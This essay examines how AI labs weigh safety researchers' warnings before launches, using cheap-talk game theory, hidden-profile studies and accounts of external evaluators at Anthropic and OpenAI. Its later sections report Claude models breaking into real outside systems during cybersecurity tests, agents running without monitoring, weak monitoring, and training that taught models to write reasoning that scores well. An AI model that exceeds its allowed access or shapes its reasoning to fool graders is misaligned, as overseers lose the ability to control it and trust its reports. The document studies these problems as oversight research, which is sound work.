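Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. These people said the unreleased models were far stronger than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only.

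OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and that it might "slow down or hold back" even at a cost. It said it had already delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Dario Amodei announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models. The timing doesn't prove that the staff's fears led to the pause, and nobody has published an account of how Anthropic made the decision.

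Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If that is true, a regular meeting could help. But Altman and Amodei had both publicly called for slower development by then, which suggests that executives knew a good deal about the risks. Employees feared that they would choose profit over safety anyway. More information would not change the mind of an executive who already knows the danger and has decided to accept it.

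Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining rather than safety. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

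The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that AI far more capable than humans would be safe. He stayed in his job. Staff who agreed this closely about the danger still disagreed about whether to go on working. They disagreed mainly about competitors, whom no meeting inside Anthropic could bind.

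David Robinson's complaint was more about how OpenAI worked from day to day. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That was an average of one launch every three or four months over the three and a half years before he resigned. He published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices, but thought the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster.

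Robinson had considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big changes, and concluded that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company. If he is right, a weekly forum could easily become one more thing for tired people to prepare for. Rowe's scientists were busy too, but they came to the Soviets to discuss their main work, and a successful meeting could bring that work more staff and equipment.

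OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It had done both in the two weeks before the essay appeared. It also promised stronger security in its test systems, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour during training. OpenAI did not answer his point about the lack of time.

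Other departures fit the pattern but prove little. According to a timeline compiled by Gizmodo, OpenAI lost the leaders of several safety teams between 2024 and 2026 and dissolved some of the teams. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026, and that their exact reasons varied. People also leave fast-growing companies for better jobs or because they are tired. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if it had good grounds, the dismissals may have made other researchers more careful about what they wrote down and whom they told.

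### Which cases become public

Nearly all these cases are public because something went wrong, somebody resigned or a company chose to explain itself. When a warning succeeds, people outside the lab often never hear about it. If a tester had described the flattery clearly in April 2025, for example, OpenAI might have spent another week on training and released a better update. The public cases therefore probably make the labs' reviews look less effective than they are.

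Some failures stay hidden too. A team may ignore a warning and get lucky, or nobody may connect a later accident with the advice that could have prevented it. Microsoft's tests in India did no known harm, and the public learned about them only because former OpenAI employees objected to the missing review. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about the objections they overrule and to announce the launches they cancel, since cancelling makes them look responsible.

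The cases show that researchers can stop a launch and that they can fail to, but not how often either happens. To find out, a lab would have to record every serious objection raised before a launch, what the company did about it and how the model later behaved. The record would have to include false alarms, because without them a researcher who objected to every launch would look like a good judge of risk.

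## Does honest advice survive when the two sides want different things?

Advice that the decider cannot check can stay honest only by being imprecise when the two sides want different things. If the adviser wants slightly more caution than the decider does, the decider will believe a rough warning but not a precise one. If their aims are far enough apart, the decider learns nothing from the advice. Advice can be more honest when the decider can check the evidence or when the two expect to deal with each other again.

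In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economic theorists Crawford and Sobel modelled an adviser who knows more than the decider and wants something a little different. In their model, the adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the advice can be more informative when the two sides' aims are closer.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Suppose a safety researcher knows exactly how risky a launch is. The risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The chief executive must choose a level of caution without knowing the risk, where 0 might mean immediate release to everybody and 1 no release. The executive wants caution equal to the risk. The researcher wants it higher by a fixed amount, b, which economists call the bias, although the researcher may have better judgment. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between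 the caution it wanted and the caution it got. Both know all of this, including b, except that only the researcher knows the risk. The researcher can say anything without penalty, and the executive cannot check it. Economists call this "cheap talk".

If the bias is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.40, the researcher wants caution of 0.45. If the executive took every number literally, the researcher would report 0.45. If the executive anticipated this and subtracted 0.05, the researcher would report 0.50. Whatever fixed discount the executive applies, the researcher does best to report the true risk plus that discount plus 0.05, so the executive cannot rely on exact numbers.

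Vague messages can work where exact ones fail. Suppose the researcher can say only "low", "medium" or "high", and the executive takes these to mean a risk below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The executive then sets the level of caution at the middle of the range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A researcher who knows that the risk is 0.10 would like caution of 0.15. "Low" produces 0.08 too little and "medium" produces 0.15 too much, so the researcher does better by truthfully saying "low".

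A researcher whose finding falls exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between their messages, so the caution this researcher wants (the boundary plus b) must lie halfway between the executive's two responses. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N different messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.05, this is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof of the general theorem, which still holds.

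With a bias of 0.2, only two messages are possible, one for values below 0.1 and one for values above it. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the researcher's messages convey nothing useful, and the executive can do no better than choose 0.5 every time. The executive's average squared error is about 0.016 with a bias of 0.05, 0.061 with a bias of 0.2, and 0.083 with a bias of 0.25 or more.

The researcher also loses when nothing useful is said. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same theory to measure the honesty of language models, puts the decider's loss in that case at 1/12 and the adviser's at 1/12 plus b squared. If researchers could bind themselves to report the exact truth, they would lose only b squared, so even a biased researcher should welcome a way to prove what the tests found.

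All these figures are for the case where the two sides communicate as well as they can. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that they can also settle into a pattern in which the decider ignores everything the adviser says, so the adviser has no reason to say anything meaningful. This can happen even if both want exactly the same thing, so a safety forum that people regard as a formality could stay one even if nobody's aims are at fault.

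### Why the gravest warnings are the least precise

Each range is wider than the last, so the most serious message covers the widest range. With a bias of 0.05, "low" covers about an eighth of the scale and "high" covers more than half. With a bias of 0.2, the only warning available covers everything from 0.1 to 1. The executive responds to it with caution of 0.55, whether the researcher has found a modest problem or a near-certain disaster. A researcher who always wants more caution is believable when reassuring, but would be tempted to sound the alarm even when the problem is not serious.

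Product staff are biased advisers too, but they usually want somewhat less caution than the executive. This reverses the pattern for safety researchers, so product staff give vague reassurances and precise admissions of danger. An executive should therefore pay close attention when a product manager wants to postpone a launch, just as when a safety researcher thinks there has been enough testing.

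Imperfect tests make the problem worse. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, considered an adviser who has the right answer with probability t and otherwise has a random number, and can't tell which. The ranges then grow by 4b/t instead of 4b. With a bias of 0.05 and a test that is right half the time, the researcher can send only two believable messages instead of three. If it is right a fifth of the time or less, no message is believable.

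An adviser whose leanings are hard to predict can do much better. Ottaviani also analyzed a case in which the adviser is equally likely to want more caution or less. A report of 0.50 might come from a cautious adviser who found a risk of 0.45 or an impatient one who found 0.55. The average is 0.50, so the executive can take the number literally. With a bias of 0.05 either way, the error falls from 0.016 to about 0.0023. An executive may therefore give more weight to a researcher who has sometimes argued for release than to one who always argues for delay. This only works if the executive can't tell which way the adviser leans, and a job title with "safety" in it strongly suggests a lean toward caution.

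People seem to discount biased advice, though not as neatly as in the theory. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two actions to someone who could also choose neither. When the deciders knew the expert gained more from one action, as a salesperson might from a higher commission, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to choose neither.

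### Letting the adviser decide

If biased advice is this imprecise, the executive could let the researcher choose the level of caution. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decision-maker does better to hand over control than to listen to advice, unless the two sides' aims differ greatly relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. The researcher would always set caution too high by b, so the executive's average squared error would be b squared. Ottaviani also calculated the result of letting the adviser choose any level of caution up to a cap of 1 − b.

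| Bias | Believable messages | Error from listening | Error from handing over | Error from handing over with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.05, the executive loses more than six times as much by listening to advice as by handing over the decision, because a known, steady tilt towards caution does less harm than losing most of the information. Handing over the decision is still better at a bias of 0.25, where talk is useless, and only becomes worse than deciding without advice when the bias passes about 0.29.

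For an AI lab, this is an argument for giving safety researchers the right to make some decisions as well as a seat at a meeting. For example, they might be allowed to delay any launch by up to a fixed number of weeks. It is also an argument against the usual compromise, in which the researchers decide but the chief executive can overrule them. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the person who holds it worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A researcher who expects to be overruled has a reason to slant the case again.

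The result depends on several assumptions that a lab may not meet. The theory assumes that the executive knows nothing about the risk, but a real one also learns about it from product staff, outside testers and rivals' launches. The executive must also commit to handing over the decision, which is hard for somebody who can reverse that later. The table measures errors from the executive's point of view. If the executive cares less about harm to outsiders than the public would like, the researcher's "bias" may correct for this, and the public would gain even more from the handover.

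Delegating the decision to the researcher has an advantage over listening to advice only when there are several degrees of caution to choose from, as there usually are at a lab. Suppose the executive can only release or hold, and would hold if the risk were above 0.5. A researcher with a bias of 0.05 would say "hold" whenever the risk was above 0.45. The executive would follow either recommendation, knowing that the risk averages 0.725 when the researcher says "hold" and 0.225 when the researcher says "release". Listening therefore leads to the same decisions as delegating.

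Handing over a decision can also change what the adviser investigates. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn about. An expert with full control learns what is best for the expert, while one who has to persuade a decision-maker may have to learn what matters to both. In the cases they identified, the decision-maker does better by listening to the expert than by delegating. A safety team with an absolute veto might have little reason to learn how a delay affects customers.

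As a middle course, the executive can keep the decision but rule out some responses in advance. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, showed that this makes the adviser more honest and can be better for the decider than delegation. If the bias is 0.2 and the executive promises to choose a caution level of either 0.29 or 0.71, the researcher will ask for the higher level whenever the risk is above 0.3, instead of above 0.1 as before. The researcher has less reason to exaggerate because both levels are somewhat more cautious than the executive would like after hearing the advice. The executive's error falls from 0.061 to 0.039, slightly less than the error from handing over the decision.

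A frontier safety framework can work this way if it fixes the response to a test result before anyone runs the test. The first version of Anthropic's policy, which included a promise to pause, bound the company more tightly than the current one does. The company's greater freedom now probably makes its researchers' warnings harder to take at face value.

### Evidence that the other side can check

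Everything so far assumes that the executive has only the adviser's word. If the adviser can prove a finding and can hide but not falsify it, the outcome may be complete honesty. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result independently in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

The same reasoning applies to a product team that wants its test result to reassure the executive. If the team says nothing, the executive might at first assume an average risk of 0.5. Every team with a result below 0.5 would then show it. The executive would now assume that a silent team's result was between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, so teams with results below 0.75 would show theirs too. This continues until only a team with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by speaking, and the executive can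 infer that result from its silence. Safety researchers, by contrast, would gladly show a frightening result, so if they show nothing, the executive will suspect that the tests went well.

Course notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for this argument. The first is that the informed side always has the information and everybody knows that it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing. AI labs often fail the first condition. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update in April 2025, so the company could not infer anything from the lack of a bad result. A product team can also avoid awkward results by not asking for a test, and then truthfully say that it knows of no problem. An executive can draw conclusions from silence only if somebody has to run a list of tests before every launch.

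Silence is not always a bad sign in practice, either. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them. Both groups may have felt they had nothing to prove. A respected research team could make the same mistake and leave its best evidence out of a meeting because it expects people to trust its conclusion.

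TRE's scientists had the advantage that they could put a radar set in an aircraft, fly it over Salisbury and show Rowe the film. An air marshal who suspected them of favouring their own inventions could ask for a trial. A safety researcher can sometimes do the same, by getting a model to deceive a user while the chief executive watches. But it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that the next model might escape its controls.

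### What changes when they meet every week

An adviser who will be back next Sunday has more to lose by exaggerating. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) extends the theory to two people who deal with each other repeatedly and care a good deal about the future. They can reach a bargain in which the adviser tells the truth and the decider adds some extra caution in return. If the bargain must be one they would not later want to renegotiate, the decider concedes at most half the bias. With a bias of 0.2, caution would be at most 0.1 too high and the decider's squared error at most 0.01, a sixth of the error from a single conversation.

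The best theoretical argument for a regular forum is that frequent meetings give both sides more chances to reward honesty. A committee that meets only before a big launch gives its members few such chances, and each launch is important enough to tempt people to exaggerate. In a weekly meeting, a researcher can build trust by reporting that a worry was unfounded, and an executive can reward candour with a small delay or more computing power.

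The bargain would be hard to keep at a lab where people often leave. A researcher who expects to resign by spring, or an executive who thinks the next launch will decide the company's future, has little reason to protect a long relationship. People also can't earn a reputation for accuracy without evidence of who was right, and delaying a launch on a researcher's advice seldom provides any.

Concern for reputation can make even an honest adviser say less. A researcher may hold back a surprising result because colleagues who doubt it will take the next one less seriously. The people at a forum would need to treat a well-founded warning that turns out to be wrong as a normal part of the work.

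### Different aims or different beliefs?

Two people can want the same thing and still disagree about a launch because their beliefs differ. Suppose a researcher and a product manager would both delay if the chance of a serious fault were above 10 per cent, but the researcher puts the chance at 30 per cent and the manager at 5. In a different case, both put the chance at 10 per cent, but their aims differ, and only the researcher thinks the risk justifies losing a month's sales.

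Differing beliefs also distort advice. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser and a decider with the same preferences but different opinions about the facts. The adviser still withholds some findings that would lead the decider to what the adviser considers the wrong conclusion. But disagreement also encourages the adviser to look for evidence. Someone who already agrees with the decider has no need to persuade anybody (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Opinions as Incentives*, 2009). Che and Kartik concluded that a decider with many possible advisers should choose one who disagrees somewhat, and should keep the final decision, since an adviser with full control may make less effort. This counts against Dessein's case for delegation when the evidence has yet to be gathered.

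A test is more likely to help when two people hold different beliefs than when they have different aims. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, two people with different starting beliefs each expect better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose a test detects a real fault 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. The researcher, who starts at 30 per cent, expects the test to raise the manager's estimate from 5 per cent to about 10 on average. The manager expects it to lower the researcher's from 30 per cent to about 18. Both therefore have a reason to agree to the test. If they disagree only about how much a month's sales are worth, the test can't settle the argument.

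At TRE, the scientists and the air marshals shared the larger aim of winning the war, but their narrower aims differed. Cherwell cared more than the H2S team about keeping the magnetron secret, and the dispute over Window set the safety of bomber crews against that of people in British cities. The laboratory also wanted the air force to use its inventions. Many other disputes were about facts, such as how close the bombs fell to their targets, and photographs or trials could help settle those. Overall, the bias between the two sides at the Soviets seems to have been small, and they had plenty of evidence that people could check. The theory predicts that talking will work under those conditions.

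Safety and product staff at an AI lab probably differ in both beliefs and aims, although they work for the same company and neither group wants a disaster. The doubts about the GPT-4o update look mainly like a difference in beliefs, because nobody had shown what was wrong with it. The employees who feared in November 2026 that their executives would choose profit over safety were describing a difference in aims. Competition can make the two hard to tell apart. A product manager who says the risk is small may believe it, or may think a rival will release something worse anyway. One way to find out is to ask both sides, before a test, which result would change their minds. If someone can't name one, their disagreement is probably not about the risk.

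Hearing both kinds of adviser together can help the executive. Sobel describes theoretical cases in which two informed advisers both tell the whole truth if their biases are small enough. The decision-maker compares their reports and, if they differ, makes a choice that neither adviser wants, so neither gains by lying alone. But this requires both advisers to know the same facts. In a lab, the researcher knows the test results and the product manager knows the customers, so their reports may differ even when both are honest, and an executive who punished every mismatch would also punish honest advisers.

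A forum with two biased sides also needs somebody to stop them from filling the time with self-serving arguments. Dessein's *Why a Group Needs a Leader* compared committees that vote with committees in which a leader decides. A leader with the final say reduced self-serving discussion and often made better decisions than a majority vote. Having a different person lead the discussion could improve the result further by protecting the other members' right to speak. At a lab, the chief executive could decide while somebody with no stake in the launch date chose who spoke next.

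## Does a meeting bring out what only some people know?

A meeting often fails to bring out what only some of its members know. People spend most of the time discussing facts they all know, even when everybody wants the right answer. Junior staff may also keep quiet in front of those who decide their careers. Outside evaluators have helped uncover missing facts at Anthropic, but they cannot keep up with the pace of model releases and often cannot publish what they see.

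### Who knows what before a release

No one in a lab has all the facts about a new model. Safety researchers and the product team each know some of them, and so do the staff who train the model, who are usually the first to see it behave oddly.

Training staff know things that can change what a test result means. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz discusses several problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A production run had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and some AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. Training had also put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. A colleague who knew only that a model's reasoning looked honest would trust it less after learning about the grading.

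| Fact | Who usually learns it first | Why others may not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Safety researchers | The details could help an attacker |
| Odd behaviour in training | Training staff | It can look like a routine fault, and training methods are trade secrets |
| Doubts about a test | The people who ran it | A score fits into a summary more easily than a doubt |
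| Launch date and promises to customers | Product and sales staff | Contracts are confidential |
| How people use the current model | Product and support staff | Users' conversations are private |
| Rivals' plans | Executives | Much of it is rumour |

The division is probably less tidy in practice, since people in a lab have lunch together and change teams.

### How freely could people talk at TRE?

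The frank talk that Whitehead remembered at the Sunday Soviets was an exception to TRE's usual secrecy. It lasted a few hours and included only the people in the room.

People at the Sunday Soviets must have kept some secrets to themselves. The government told very few people that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German air force messages, and a visitor who knew this could hardly have told a group of young physicists. The scientists also held things back, as the centimetre radar group did with Dowding.

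Letting people speak also cannot bring out facts that nobody present knows, such as how accurate night bombing really was in the spring of 1941.

Still, an AI lab has more reason than Rowe had to worry that its staff will take what they know to a rival. Rowe's staff were not going to leave to work for Germany, but AI researchers do move between competing companies, as Jacob Coxon did from OpenAI to Anthropic.

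### When the shared facts point the wrong way

Suppose three people must choose between releasing a model to everybody and giving it to a few customers first. All three know four facts in favour of a general release: the model scores well, trial users like it, it is cheap to run and a rival has just released something similar. Each also knows two facts, unknown to the others, in favour of the limited release. The safety researcher has seen the model hide that it had failed a task, and distrusts the test meant to catch this. The product manager knows that a large customer will connect the model to its payroll, and that users seldom check the model's work. The security engineer knows that a filter fails in two languages and that the monitoring needs another month.

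Each of them knows four facts for the general release and two against it, so all three arrive in favour of it. But together they know six facts against it. If all the facts matter equally, the limited release is the better choice, but in a quick vote all three would reject it.

Discussion may not lead them to the right choice. Suppose each person has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know. Three people could bring up a shared fact, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Only one person could bring up an unshared fact, so its chance is 50 per cent. On average the group will hear 3.5 facts for the general release and three against it, and the wrong choice will still look slightly better. Inviting three more colleagues who know only the shared facts makes this worse, because the chance of hearing each shared fact rises to 98 per cent while the chance for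 each unshared fact stays at 50 per cent. Opening a meeting to more people therefore helps only if they know something different.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while each of the others had four good, four bad and eight neutral. When every student had read everything, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student read all four of that candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the four students together had all eight. Only 18 per cent of those groups chose the best candidate. The students had nothing to gain by hiding a fact, so this failure differs from slanted advice from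 someone with an interest in the outcome.

Later experiments mostly confirmed the result. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. The groups mentioned much more of the shared information than of the unshared, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

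The meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned a larger share of the unshared facts available to them. The share of the discussion spent on those facts mattered less, which suggests that mentioning every fact once is more useful than dwelling on a few. Groups that met face to face did no better than groups that communicated by computer. This is some evidence against the idea that the Soviets worked because people sat in the same room, although Philip Dee might never have received a message about bombing, since someone would have had to think of sending it to him.

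Two other experiments suggest ways to bring out unshared facts. *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling* (Stewart and Stasser, 1995) found that groups mentioned more of them when everybody knew who was the expert on what. People in a lab already know who ran the tests, but they may not know who noticed something odd in training. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all first favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even if every member's favourite was wrong, because they had to go through the evidence to settle it.

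Hearing all the facts does not always change people's minds, though. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information*, found that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it after receiving the rest, and judged the new facts by whether they fitted that preference. A chief executive who has already told customers a release date could well do the same.

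Most of these groups were students who had just met and had little at stake, and the experimenters chose facts that would mislead them. Nobody knows how often the widely known facts about a real launch support the wrong decision. When they support the right one, talking mainly about them does little harm. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly resembles a hidden profile, because everybody could see the good scores, while the testers felt uneasy and other people knew the research that might have explained why. But OpenAI knew about the testers' unease, so sharing information better would have helped only if it had also brought in the research.

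### Who speaks up in front of the boss?

A researcher may know that a fact matters and still not mention it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees of various companies for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent remembered at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Many feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers. Legal protection for people who report a danger does little to help someone who mainly fears looking foolish.

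The best-known research on the subject began with Edmondson's (1996) *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with better leadership and closer teamwork unexpectedly had more errors on record, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. Nurses in units where they expected blame kept more of their mistakes to themselves. If a product team reports no concerns before a launch, that could likewise mean either that the model is safe or that staff are afraid to speak up.

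For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is a shared belief that members can admit a mistake, ask for help or disagree without the others holding it against them. Teams with more of it discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and teams that did so tended to perform better.

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies and found that people in higher-status professions felt safer speaking up. The difference was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. Of these studies, this one is closest to Rowe's custom of asking young scientists to contradict air marshals. It suggests that much depended on Rowe himself, and that a lab could copy his meetings without getting the same candour.

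Frazier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. People who felt safer shared more information and learned more from one another. But most of this research relies on surveys, so it can't show how much of the link, if any, exists because teams that are doing well feel safer.

None of these studies took place in an AI lab. Speaking up should be less frightening for a good AI researcher, who can find another job more easily than most hospital staff can. But a nurse who reports a wrong dose can point to the chart, while a researcher with a doubt about a model may have no evidence to show. The studies support the modest claim that inviting people to speak is not enough if they expect to suffer for it, but they can't be used to estimate how many warnings a lab is missing.

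### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators depend less on the goodwill of a company's managers, and they can ask for evidence that no employee has thought to bring to a meeting. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low that July. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

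Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact parts of it, and did neither. The case shows how much a judgment can depend on a few missing examples. Anthropic's own leaders had read and approved the report containing those examples, so the case is not evidence that they lacked them.

The same August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's early warning threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, and the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed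 that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. METR (2026) had also found a weakness in this part of Anthropic's case in May, when it used non-public material to judge that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also found that staff's own experience was a poor guide to the company's overall pace. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own tasks. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on clearly specified tasks, though Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The staff weren't necessarily wrong, because they were estimating their own speed and not the company's. One researcher described trying many more ideas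 than before, and another thought hiring was the biggest cause of the speed-up. A meeting could have collected all these impressions and still badly overestimated progress, as a meeting of bomber crews might have done before the Butt Report.

Anthropic's staff made the most useful discovery before METR's staff had looked at anything. In July the company disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while putting together material for METR, the staff came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

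No meeting could have brought out the fourth incident, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it. The staff found it because they had to give somebody else a complete set of records. A colleague on another team could have asked for the same records, so this benefit does not require an outsider. But colleagues tend to accept one another's summaries.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In October, six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access "employee-like" and says it is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

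### The terms at OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI as well. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

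Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI has approved a list of employees the team may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

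The rule about conversations probably matters more than the missing chat. A junior researcher who is afraid to raise a doubt in front of a manager is unlikely to raise it with an outsider who must first tell the company. Even after an approved conversation, what the employee said may not become public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

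Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week study of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar faults. The evaluators will see at least one internal-only model, but they may publish results only about released models. They take no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which access requests it refused. Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's.

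Under one of the terms, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. Few employees have that kind of access to directors. If the evaluators find that a test misses deception, the directors should hear about it even if the test's designers and their managers would rather explain the problem away.

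### Outsiders or a meeting?

METR's outside reviews mostly help the public learn more about what Anthropic knows, while a meeting before a launch would help the chief executive learn more about what the staff know. An outside evaluator can also help the chief executive by asking for complete records and questioning people who never talk to each other, but it has little reason to find out what the company has promised its customers.

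Evaluators also take a long time. METR gathered its evidence on Anthropic's research pace from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the August report covered. During the eleven weeks of evidence gathering, OpenAI released one major model and cancelled another. A product manager and a researcher who need to share what they know before Friday cannot wait for such a review.

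Having evaluators inside the lab early partly makes up for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this work itself, but the timing of the break-in supports it. An evaluator already inside when a training run goes wrong could report it while the company still has time to change course.

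Secrecy limits both methods, and companies have good reasons for some of it. A detailed report on how someone used a model to help design a pathogen could let others do the same. Customers expect a company to keep their conversations private, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each of 200 readers had one chance in a thousand of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for 20 readers.

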